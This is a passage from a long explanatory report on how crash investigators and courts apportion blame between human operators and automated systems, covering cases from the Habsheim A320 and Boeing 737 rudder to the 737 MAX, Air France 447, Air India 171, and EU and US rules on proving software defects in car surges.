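The official commission blamed a very low flyover, a low and falling speed, engines at idle and "late application of go-around power", as Aviation Safety Network quotes it. The recorded engine speeds and the engine noise on the voice recording both showed that the two engines had reached about 83% of their rated speed five seconds after the crew applied full power, which matched their certified performance.

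The engine noise is good evidence that the engines accelerated normally once they began to speed up, but weaker evidence of when Asseline moved the levers. He said he moved them earlier than the data showed. An amateur video provides a check on the aircraft's height and movement regardless of who held the recorders, but it does not show the levers.

Asseline's acoustics expert claimed that a recording from the airfield contained the sound of an engine surge, a disruption of the airflow through an engine. Plantin de Hugues concluded that the noise came from someone inflating a hot-air balloon. A surge sounds more like a series of gunshots, and the same noise could be heard after the crash, when the aircraft's engines could no longer have made it.

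In January 1991 a French court convicted Asseline and another expert, Jacquet, of defamation for alleging that officials had manipulated the recorders. French law generally requires a person accused of defamation to prove that the statement was true or made in good faith. The conviction therefore means that the two men had not proved tampering, but it does not establish that the recorders were authentic.

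In 1997 a criminal court convicted Asseline, his first officer, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club of involuntary manslaughter. After an appeal in 1998, Asseline's sentence was ten months in prison and ten months on probation. France's highest court made his conviction final on 23 May 2000, nearly 12 years after the crash. That court rules only on points of law, so its decision did not settle the Lausanne institute's claim. The official account is still much more likely than a substitution, because the sound and the data agree, and someone would have had to falsify both recordings consistently.

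A justice ministry note of July 1989 set out a stricter procedure, in which a police officer hands the recorders to the BEA and both sides document the transfer. The BEA quickly copies the recordings and returns the originals to the same officer. A senior aviation official later suggested adding seals, a police escort and marked tapes, arguing that these would protect honest investigators from accusations. If the police hold a sealed original, a court can test a later claim of tampering by comparing the original with the copy.

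### The NTSB party system

The NTSB has roughly 400 employees to handle about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency makes up for its small staff by designating organisations with relevant expertise as parties, which send specialists to help establish the facts. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, is always a party to aviation investigations. The other parties usually include the operator, the aircraft manufacturer and the engine manufacturer, according to NTSB guidance (2024).

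In a major investigation, the specialists join groups led by NTSB employees. Each group examines one subject, such as the engines, the flight controls or the recorders, and documents what it finds. The parties can then propose conclusions, but only the NTSB analyses the facts, decides the probable cause and makes recommendations.

The case for the system is strong. No agency of that size could employ an expert on every component of every aircraft, and a manufacturer that learns of a fault can start fixing it before the final report. The parties' opposing interests also provide a check, since the manufacturer has a reason to look for crew mistakes, while the airline and the pilots' union have reasons to look for faults in the aircraft. That check is weaker when a private pilot dies alone, because the manufacturers may then be the only parties who know the aircraft in detail.

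The main criticism is that companies with much to lose take part, while the people likely to sue them are left out. A manufacturer's engineers see the evidence early and can influence which tests the group runs. The NTSB bars lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers from serving as party representatives, under rules reproduced by FindLaw. Participants must also certify that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but in the NTSB form they sign, they acknowledge that facts learned in the investigation may eventually be used in court. The manufacturer can therefore enter a lawsuit with a much better understanding of the evidence than the victims' families have.

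The NTSB can remove a party that disobeys instructions or harms the investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, for releasing information before the agency had checked it. Tesla said it had decided to withdraw. The NTSB loses some of a company's help by removing it, but can still demand evidence by subpoena.

### What a court may use

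Under title 49, section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB "report of the Board" may be admitted or used in a civil damages case. Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) limits that term to the report containing the Board's determinations, including probable cause, so the ban does not cover investigators' factual reports.

| Material | Use in a US civil damages case |
|---|---|
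| The Board's report and probable cause | Barred |
| Investigators' factual reports, measurements and photographs | Allowed if they meet the ordinary rules of evidence |
| Testimony by NTSB staff | Limited to facts; no opinions on the cause |
| Published parts of a cockpit voice transcript | Available to both sides |
| Unpublished parts of that transcript | Available only if a judge reviews them privately and finds that a fair trial requires them |

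The restriction on unpublished transcripts protects the crew's privacy, but a judge can lift it for a party who needs the evidence, according to Alan Armstrong Law's *FLIGHTWATCH*.

The ban on using the NTSB's report in court keeps the agency from becoming a witness for one side. It also lets the agency name a probable cause on evidence that might not satisfy a court, without deciding who pays. Supporters expect companies to be more candid if the agency's conclusions cannot be used against them, but this benefit is probably limited because a damaging test result or design document can still reach the jury.

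Because of this protection, even if the NTSB finds that a design fault caused a crash, the victims' families have to prove it again with their own experts. The rule also stops a manufacturer from showing the jury a finding of pilot error, but a large company can more easily afford to repeat the analysis than a family can. In the Katy case, neither the victim's family nor Tesla can use the Board's eventual conclusion about the cause in the civil suit. The ban does not cover the driver's criminal trial, although other rules of evidence may still keep the report out.

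### Why most road crashes are different

US police record about six million road crashes a year. The NTSB's 500 or so non-aviation cases also cover railways, ships and pipelines, but even if all of them were road crashes, it would investigate fewer than one crash in 10,000.

After most other crashes, no independent body takes custody of the car's data. The wreck may go to a salvage yard or an insurer, and the vehicle log may exist only on the manufacturer's servers. Police can examine the scene and often read the event data recorder, but they may have to ask the manufacturer to interpret the rest, and nobody with an opposing interest has to be present when it does.

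Reading and checking an aircraft's recorders alone can take several months, so investigating every road crash as thoroughly would be impractical. The effort is justified in aviation because a single crash may kill hundreds of people and reveal a fault in aircraft that are still flying. A software fault in a car can also affect millions of vehicles, but the evidence is spread across many smaller crashes, most of which nobody investigates this thoroughly.

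## What has decided between crew and automation in air crashes?

A flight recorder shows what an aircraft did, but it may not show whether a pilot or a machine caused it. In several disputes, investigators needed evidence from outside the crash, such as the manufacturer's internal messages or the account of a crew who had survived the same fault.

### The Boeing 737 rudder

United Airlines Flight 585 was approaching Colorado Springs on 3 March 1991 when it rolled to the right and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. After a 21-month investigation, the NTSB could not decide whether the cause was a fault in the flight controls or a violent swirl of air from the nearby mountains. On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427 flew through the wake of another airliner near Pittsburgh, rolled to the left and crashed within half a minute, killing 132 people.

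Both aircraft were Boeing 737s. Their recorders did not save the positions of the rudder pedals or of the rudder itself, the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right. The NTSB calculated from Flight 427's recorded movements that the rudder had swung fully left and stayed there. Boeing suggested that a pilot, startled by the wake, had pressed the left pedal and held it down. Investigators could not refute this suggestion from the recorder data, and it resembles the argument for pedal misapplication in cars.

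As a party to the investigation, Boeing supplied design data, simulators and engineers. Investigators suspected a hydraulic valve that turned pedal movements into rudder movements. It had one slide inside another, so that if one jammed, the other could still control the rudder. In August 1996 investigators chilled the unit from Flight 427 and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it, and the outer slide jammed. A Boeing engineer who studied the results that October noticed that, with the outer slide jammed, a hard press on the pedal could push the inner slide too far and send the fluid the wrong way. The rudder would then move in the opposite direction to the pedal.

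The tests showed that a reversal was possible, but not that one had happened. The valve from Flight 427 had no marks from a jam, and the temperature change in the test was more extreme than the aircraft would have experienced.

By then, investigators had a crew to interview. On 9 June 1996 Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, another 737, was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, when it suddenly swung and rolled to the right. The captain pressed hard on the left rudder pedal, but it felt stiff and the aircraft did not respond normally. He countered the roll with the control wheel and uneven engine power, and landed the aircraft. All 53 people on board survived.

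Speed probably saved the Eastwind flight. It was flying at about 250 knots, fast enough for the controls on the wings to overcome a fully deflected rudder. The USAir flight was at about 190 knots, close to the minimum speed at which those controls can do so. Its pilots also pulled back on the control column, which raised that minimum.

Boeing attributed the Eastwind incident to the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections. The NTSB found that the rudder had moved farther than the yaw damper could have moved it. The agency also judged that the first officer's grunts on the USAir voice recorder were consistent with straining against a pedal that would not move.

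In March 1999 the NTSB concluded that Flight 427's rudder had "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command because the valve had jammed. Two years later it revised its report on Flight 585 to give the same cause. Boeing had argued that the evidence was insufficient to establish a probable cause, and nobody found physical proof of a jam. But the valve fault explained all three events, while the alternative required a startled pilot at Pittsburgh, a freak wind at Colorado Springs and a faulty yaw damper at Richmond. US regulators later ordered airlines to replace the rudder control system on every 737.

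### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped sharply. It dropped again less than three minutes later. Passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The flight data recorder showed that the aircraft's computers had commanded the drops, although turbulence is the usual cause of such injuries. When the captain pulled back on his sidestick, the aircraft at first did not respond.

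The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the commands to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls (loses much of its lift), so the A330's flight-control computers automatically lower the nose when the angle is dangerously high. The true angle in cruise was about 2°, but one of the aircraft's three air-data units was sending brief spikes of about 50°.

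Airbus had designed the computers to reject such spikes. In its final report in December 2011, the ATSB explained why the protection failed:

1. The computers compared the readings from all three units and normally used the average of the first two.
2. If one of those two readings differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
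3. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight. A shorter spike did not trigger this.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the current readings again. If a second spike was present at that moment, it passed straight into the calculation.

The computers averaged a false reading of 50° and a true reading of 2° to get 26°, classified that as an imminent stall, and pushed the nose down.

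Airbus held the specification of this algorithm, and its engineers helped the ATSB reproduce the fault. The recorder had captured both the spikes and the aircraft's response, so the finding did not depend on trusting Airbus. The company also had little to gain by blaming its own design. It changed the algorithm across the fleet.

Nobody found out what started the spikes. The false angle matched the number the computers would get by reading the aircraft's altitude as an angle, so the air-data unit had probably attached the wrong label to correct altitude data. The ATSB and the manufacturers examined software errors, hardware faults, radio interference and particles from space, but could not make the unit fail in this way. The ATSB knew of only three such failures, including this one, in more than 128 million hours of operation. One of the other two involved the same unit, two years earlier.

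The plaintiffs in the Bookout case against Toyota could not identify a trigger either, but their Camry had saved no evidence that its software had failed. In the Qantas case, the recording contained the false data, so not knowing the trigger left doubt about how likely the fault was to return, but not about whether it had caused the drops.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

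Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, tended to lift the nose at high angles of attack. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

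On any one flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The crew brought the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing's first public explanations emphasised what the pilots should have done. On 6 November 2018 it issued a bulletin reminding airlines of an existing procedure in which pilots switch off the electric motor of a stabiliser that moves by itself. The bulletin did not mention MCAS. Later that month, Boeing pointed out that a different crew had followed the procedure on the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely.

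That earlier flight is less damaging to the Lion Air pilots who crashed than it seems. According to Indonesian investigators, a third pilot was in the cockpit and helped to diagnose the problem. The captain's maintenance report then left out the most alarming symptoms, so the next crew did not know what they were facing. The Eastwind crew's survival had helped to clear earlier pilots by revealing a fault. Boeing cited the Lion Air crew's survival to suggest that the fault was manageable, but anyone who examined that flight's recorder in time could also have found the fault.

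Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to react within a few seconds. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS moving the stabiliser, but not with the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. On the Lion Air flight, the captain's control column shook throughout to warn of a stall that was not happening. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result "catastrophic".

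Only Boeing's records could show what it had known about MCAS and whom it had told. Boeing first planned for the software to move the stabiliser by only 0.6°, and only at high speed. It later allowed MCAS to move it further, and to act at low speeds too. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, discovered the low-speed version in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn left MCAS out of its requirements. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain it either.

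Boeing gave these messages to prosecutors in early 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until that October, nearly a year after the first crash. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022. Boeing's admission still stands, but the acquittal is a reason not to attribute the whole failure to him. Indonesian investigators had listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, poor maintenance and weak coordination between the pilots.

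In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability in a US federal court in Chicago for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight. It admitted that the aircraft had been unsafe and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline, while the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Investigators continued to disagree about the crew's role after the agreement.

The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the electric motor, as Boeing's procedure required. But they had left the engines near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made it extremely hard to move the stabiliser by hand. The crew appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In their final report in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that good crew management, including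 control of the speed, would have saved the aircraft. It also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault.

Each side in that argument has a national interest, since one country's airline flew the aircraft and the other's manufacturer built it. But the criticism of the Ethiopian report did not come only from Boeing's home country. France's BEA, which had read the recorders, also criticised it for neglecting the crew's performance. The two positions are compatible, because a better response by the crew might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing had designed a system in which one broken sensor made that response necessary.

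### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 had sent automatic fault messages that pointed to a problem with its speed measurements, so investigators first suspected the Pitot probes, small tubes on the outside of the aircraft that measure air pressure. The flight recorders lay on the seabed, 3,900 metres down, for almost two years. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, could see how the pilots had responded only when it read the recorders in May 2011.

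The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the computers found that the speeds they were receiving disagreed. They disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without the automatic protection against a stall. The table gives the BEA's sequence:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
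|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up; a displayed speed soon falls from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot selects full power and keeps pulling up |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
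| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings stop |

The correct response to losing the airspeed readings was to hold a suitable pitch and engine power until they returned. The aircraft was otherwise sound. The BEA found that the engines had always responded to the crew and the rudder, elevators and other control surfaces had moved as the pilots commanded. It concluded that "inappropriate pilot inputs" had taken the aircraft outside its safe limits in under a minute.

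The design made that mistake harder to recognise and correct. The computers had detected the conflict between the speeds, but the cockpit display showed the crew a rapidly changing list of its consequences and no message identifying the conflict itself. Green guidance bars disappeared and reappeared on the flight display, and may have suggested that the pilot should keep the nose up. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack.

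The stall warning was especially misleading. The software treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. Early in the fall, at about 35,000 feet, the aircraft was already so deeply stalled that the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two of those occasions, he then pulled up and the warning stopped.

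The recorder saved the speeds on the left-hand and standby displays but not on the right-hand one, where the pilot was sitting. The BEA could establish only that his display had been wrong for at most 61 seconds. It could not check exactly what speed he saw when he made his first inputs, which matters for judging them.

Before Air France Flight 447 crashed, Airbus, Air France and the regulators had shared reports of other flights that lost their speed readings. They concentrated on replacing the probes, and Air France had modified its first aircraft only two days before the crash. The BEA found that the same reports contained a warning about crews, who had repeatedly failed to use the procedure for unreliable speeds. The companies and regulators thought the procedure was controlling the risk because those flights had stayed close to their intended paths. Neither co-pilot on Flight 447 had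 practised the procedure, or flown the aircraft manually, at high altitude.

French judges disagreed for years about whether those failures made the companies criminally responsible. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial, and a criminal court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the criminal court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash.

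On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d’appel de Paris lists four faults by Airbus:

- The cockpit display gave no message explaining the origin of the failure.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had classified the loss of speed readings as "major" when it should have been "hazardous", which deprived the European regulator of grounds to demand better training or stop the flights.
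- It had been slow to warn airlines about the incidents.

The court also found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had not acted on its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty, and rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

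The case on training is more persuasive than those on the missing message and the stall recovery procedure, because practice at high altitude could have changed both how the pilot first handled the aircraft and how he understood the warning. The message might have led the crew to the right procedure sooner, but the second co-pilot had recognised the loss of speeds within 11 seconds without it. A stall recovery procedure helps only a crew who know they are stalling, and the BEA concluded that these pilots never realised they were.

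The court and the BEA also seem to differ on whether the captain could have saved the flight. The court relied on experts who said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The captain returned when it was at about that height and falling, but the BEA thought it was by then "doubtless already too late".

The convictions are not final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court and pointed out that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France also said it would appeal. The pilots' union SNPL, in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), welcomed the judgment as an essential step in recognising who was responsible.

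### Was the Air France crew a "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. In her account, this protects the reputations of the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Flight 447 was one of her main examples.

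Much of the case fits. The automation flew the plane until it met a problem it could not handle, then returned control to two surprised pilots without indicating why. They had little recent experience of flying by hand because the automation normally did it. Airbus and Air France blamed the pilots in court, where the pilots could not answer because they were dead. No court convicted either company until almost 17 years after the crash.

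The Air France pilots are hard to describe as having "little control", because after the autopilot disconnected they had more direct control over the aircraft than before, and it responded to their inputs. The MAX crews fit Elish's description better, because software that Boeing had not properly explained to pilots was moving the stabiliser against them. The Air France pilots lacked understanding, so the idea covers them only if control includes having the information and training needed to use it.

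Comparing a crew with others can help show whether its failure was personal or predictable. The BEA found that crews on earlier flights had also ignored stall warnings or treated them as false, and judged that other pilots would probably fail to react to the first warning, as this crew did. That supports Elish's argument. But those other crews did not lose their aircraft. The comparison therefore excuses missing the procedure, which was common, more than it excuses a sustained climb into a stall, which was not.

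The 2026 judgment also complicates her account. DW reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone. That phrase would be hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings about the pilots' inputs if it described causes, so it makes more sense as a statement about who should answer for the deaths. Elish's idea is a useful warning against stopping an investigation at the last human action. It can't show how much responsibility belongs to design and training, because that depends on the evidence about them.

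### Air India Flight 171

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report in July 2025. *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (James, 2026) reports that the switches controlling the fuel supply to the two engines had gone from RUN to CUTOFF about three seconds after lift-off, and both engines lost thrust.

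The recorded changes were about a second apart. On the voice recorder, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB did not identify the speakers. About ten seconds after the first change, the switches began to return to RUN. The engines started to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

Many commentators quickly concluded that a pilot had moved the switches. A pilot normally has to lift each switch past a lock before moving it, so an accidental knock should not be enough. Others suspected the aircraft. The AAIB noted a 2018 FAA warning that the locks on some Boeing switches might be disengaged. The warning was advisory, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. The Week's *Die another day* (2026) describes a further suspicion, that the 787's computers had issued an unintended command.

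These theories predict different evidence. If a lock failed, something still had to push both switches in the same direction within about a second. If a common-cause electrical fault imitated the movement, the recorder might have saved a false CUTOFF signal while the switches stayed at RUN. The pilots' exchange and the later return to RUN suggest that the switches did move, since a false signal would also have had to disappear for each engine when the crew tried to restart it. But a pilot who felt the engines fail might have assumed that his colleague had cut the fuel, and the restart procedure involves moving the switches. Even proof that someone moved the switches by hand would not show who did it or whether it was deliberate.

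The published evidence about the locks is also unclear. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reports that the Indian government said in July 2026 that investigators had found no abnormality in the crashed aircraft's locking mechanism and were still examining the unit that holds the thrust controls. But The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) links the finding to a different aircraft, whose pilot had reported a defective switch on a flight from Heathrow to Bengaluru that February. India's aviation regulator had told Boeing to test that switch's lock. If that account is right, the test is weak evidence about Flight 171, and the manufacturer examined its own part, though on the regulator's orders.

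The investigators also have evidence that outsiders cannot assess. In July 2026, The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reported that the investigators had reviewed the cockpit recording and done a "psychological autopsy", which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The court filing did not name the person studied. Such a study could make a deliberate act seem more or less plausible, but it cannot establish who touched a switch. The sound of the switches on the recording might be more useful, just as the clicks of the trim button were after the A310 crash in Thailand.

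Relatives and campaigners have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. The government opposed a separate investigation at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). James reports that the AAIB told the court it cannot legally share the cockpit recordings. The government said the final report, which it had expected by October, needed another two to three weeks.

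The latest official finding on the cause is therefore still preliminary. It is that the switches changed position and the engines lost thrust, with no explanation of how or why. Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AAIB repeated that it had never meant the preliminary report to assign blame.

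## Who should have to prove the fault?

Air accident investigators can leave a cause undetermined, as the NTSB did for years after the Colorado Springs crash. A court has to decide for one side even when the evidence is thin, and the burden of proof determines which side loses. In most countries the injured person bears that burden, even though the manufacturer holds most of the useful evidence in a dispute over software.

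### When the proof is in the defendant's code

An injured driver who sues a manufacturer has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In the United States, the driver must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find a defect, or the judge can end the case without a trial. The driver must then persuade the jury.

Software faults are expensive to prove. If a steering rod snaps, the driver's engineer can examine the broken ends. A software fault may leave no physical trace in the wreck, so the engineer has to look for it in the source code, which the driver can usually get only by suing. The driver's lawyer therefore has to spend money on the case before anyone on the driver's side knows whether the code contains a fault.

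A driver with a broken arm and a $60,000 claim could not justify a $1.5 million code review like the one in the Toyota litigation, even if the car was at fault. The ordinary rule that the plaintiff must prove the fault therefore screens out valid but small claims as well as weak ones.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

US courts have long had a rule for products that fail without leaving proof of the reason. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, set it out in section 3 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow. A jury may infer that a defect existed when the product was sold, without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that "ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and, in the particular case, was not solely the result of something else.

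In one of the Restatement's examples, a driver stops a new car at a red light and leans back. The seat collapses, which makes her hit the accelerator, and the car surges into traffic. A fire then destroys the seat. She does not have to prove what was wrong with the seat, because seats without defects do not collapse when people lean back. A vehicle log would correctly show that her foot pressed the accelerator, even though the car was at fault.

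Both conditions are hard to meet in most surge claims, because pedal error is the usual cause of surges and a driver's sincere memory of braking does not rule it out. They are even harder to meet if the car is old, because wear and bad repairs then become plausible causes too.

The driver does not have to rule out every conceivable alternative. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a family blamed a kitchen fire on a refrigerator, and the defendants blamed the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had given specific reasons to reject the stove as the source. A driver needs similar evidence against a pedal error, such as video of steady brake lights.

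Some drivers have won without identifying a specific defect. Kathleen Jarvis said her six-day-old Ford Aerostar van took off when she started it and that she pumped the brake with both feet. Ford said she had pressed the wrong pedal. Her expert suspected the cruise control, and other Aerostar owners described similar surges. The jury put 65% of the fault on Ford and 35% on Jarvis. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but in 2002 a federal appeals court restored it, holding that New York law did not require her to identify a specific defect.

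The South Carolina Supreme Court was stricter in *Watson v. Ford* (2010), when it overturned an $18 million verdict over a Ford Explorer. The plaintiffs' expert blamed electromagnetic interference but had not tested his theory. A driver who names a cause therefore risks having the judge exclude the theory, which may leave the jury with little reason to infer a defect. Judge Selna's ruling for Ida St. John, however, shows that some courts will accept expert evidence of what the software could do, without proof of what it did.

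Jarvis's van kept no record of the pedals that could contradict her. A driver who told the same story today would probably face a log showing the accelerator at 100%. The inference is also optional, so a jury that believes the log can refuse to draw it.

### The European Union's presumptions

A presumption is stronger than an inference because the court must accept the presumed fact unless the other side rebuts it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people several presumptions, but only for products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. Older summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give 9 December because they predate a May 2026 correction. Cars already on European roads generally stay under the previous 1985 law, which has no such presumptions.

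The Directive treats software as a product and covers faults that arise after the sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the car went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from software that the manufacturer still controlled, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a driver whose vehicle log is in a format that only the manufacturer can read. Mondaq's *Defective by design* calls the right to disclosure the Directive's most significant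 innovation. Many European courts have had much weaker powers to order disclosure than US courts, where discovery is already broad.

Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the claimant, then lists the situations in which the court must presume part of the case:

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Possible example in a surge case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | The manufacturer withholds the vehicle log |
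| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The brakes fall short of the legal standard |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | Video shows the car surging with its brake lights on |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | A car with a proven throttle fault surges into a wall |
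| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The code is too complex for the claimant's experts to test fully |

Even where the law requires an event data recorder, a missing one would probably not trigger the safety-rule presumption, because a recorder documents crashes and does little to prevent them.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In a surge case, it could try to show that the alleged fault cannot occur in that car's circuits, or that the driver pressed the accelerator. It would use much the same evidence as it does now, but it would lose if that evidence was missing or unconvincing. It also has a separate defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A rare software fault might qualify, but the manufacturer would have to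 prove that nobody, including outside experts, could have found it.

The last presumption in the table is the most relevant to complex software, and its effect depends on what "likely" means. German judges normally have to be almost certain of a fact before accepting it, so a claimant who has to show only that a defect is likely has a substantially lighter burden. The presumption may add little in countries where claimants ordinarily have to show only that a fact is more likely than not. National courts will probably disagree about the meaning of "likely" until the EU's Court of Justice decides it.

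Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, but it is unclear how many of the 27 countries will finish in time. If a country misses the deadline, drivers there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private carmaker, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

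In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which covered claims that someone had been careless in making or using an artificial intelligence system. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. An injured person can still sue a manufacturer under the product liability rules, but a claim that a company ran a fleet of automated cars carelessly, for example, depends on each country's ordinary negligence law.

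### The Gangneung crash

South Korea has had a limited presumption since 2018, and a crash in Gangneung tested it. On 6 December 2022, Choi was driving her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Do-hyun, in a Tivoli Air SUV. The SUV hit a small car ahead, then sped on for about 30 seconds, through four intersections, before it struck a kerb and fell into an underpass. Do-hyun died, and Choi suffered serious injuries.

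The family sued the manufacturer, KG Mobility (formerly SsangYong), alleging that the engine control software had caused the surge and that the automatic emergency braking should have prevented the crash. The EDR recorded the accelerator at 100% for the last five seconds before the crash, and the National Forensic Service attributed the crash to the driver pressing the wrong pedal.

The family's best opportunity to challenge the EDR data was a test on the same road, which the court allowed at their request, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"No Possibility of Pedal Misoperation" Conclusion*. On 19 April 2024, police closed the road and a driver fully pressed the accelerator in a car of the same model while a court-appointed expert supervised. If the crashed car had gained speed more slowly than the test car, either the record of a fully pressed pedal was wrong or the comparison was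 flawed.

The test car reached higher speeds than the crashed car. Yeom Geon-woong, a professor of police and fire administration, says in The Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause* that the difference was 8 to 14 km/h and the court did not consider it significant. The earlier collision could have damaged the crashed car. KG Mobility also objected that the crash happened on an uphill road and the test on flat ground, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KG Mobility refutes results of re-enactment test*.

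Simple physics suggests that the slope could explain the gap. If the difference built up over the five seconds the EDR recorded, a slope of about 4.5% to 8% would be enough, and a surveyor could measure whether the road was that steep. Even if the road was flatter, the gap would not fit the family's theory well. If faulty software had opened the throttle fully, the crashed car should have accelerated as hard as the test car. To explain the slower acceleration, the software would have had to open the throttle only partly while the EDR recorded a fully pressed pedal.

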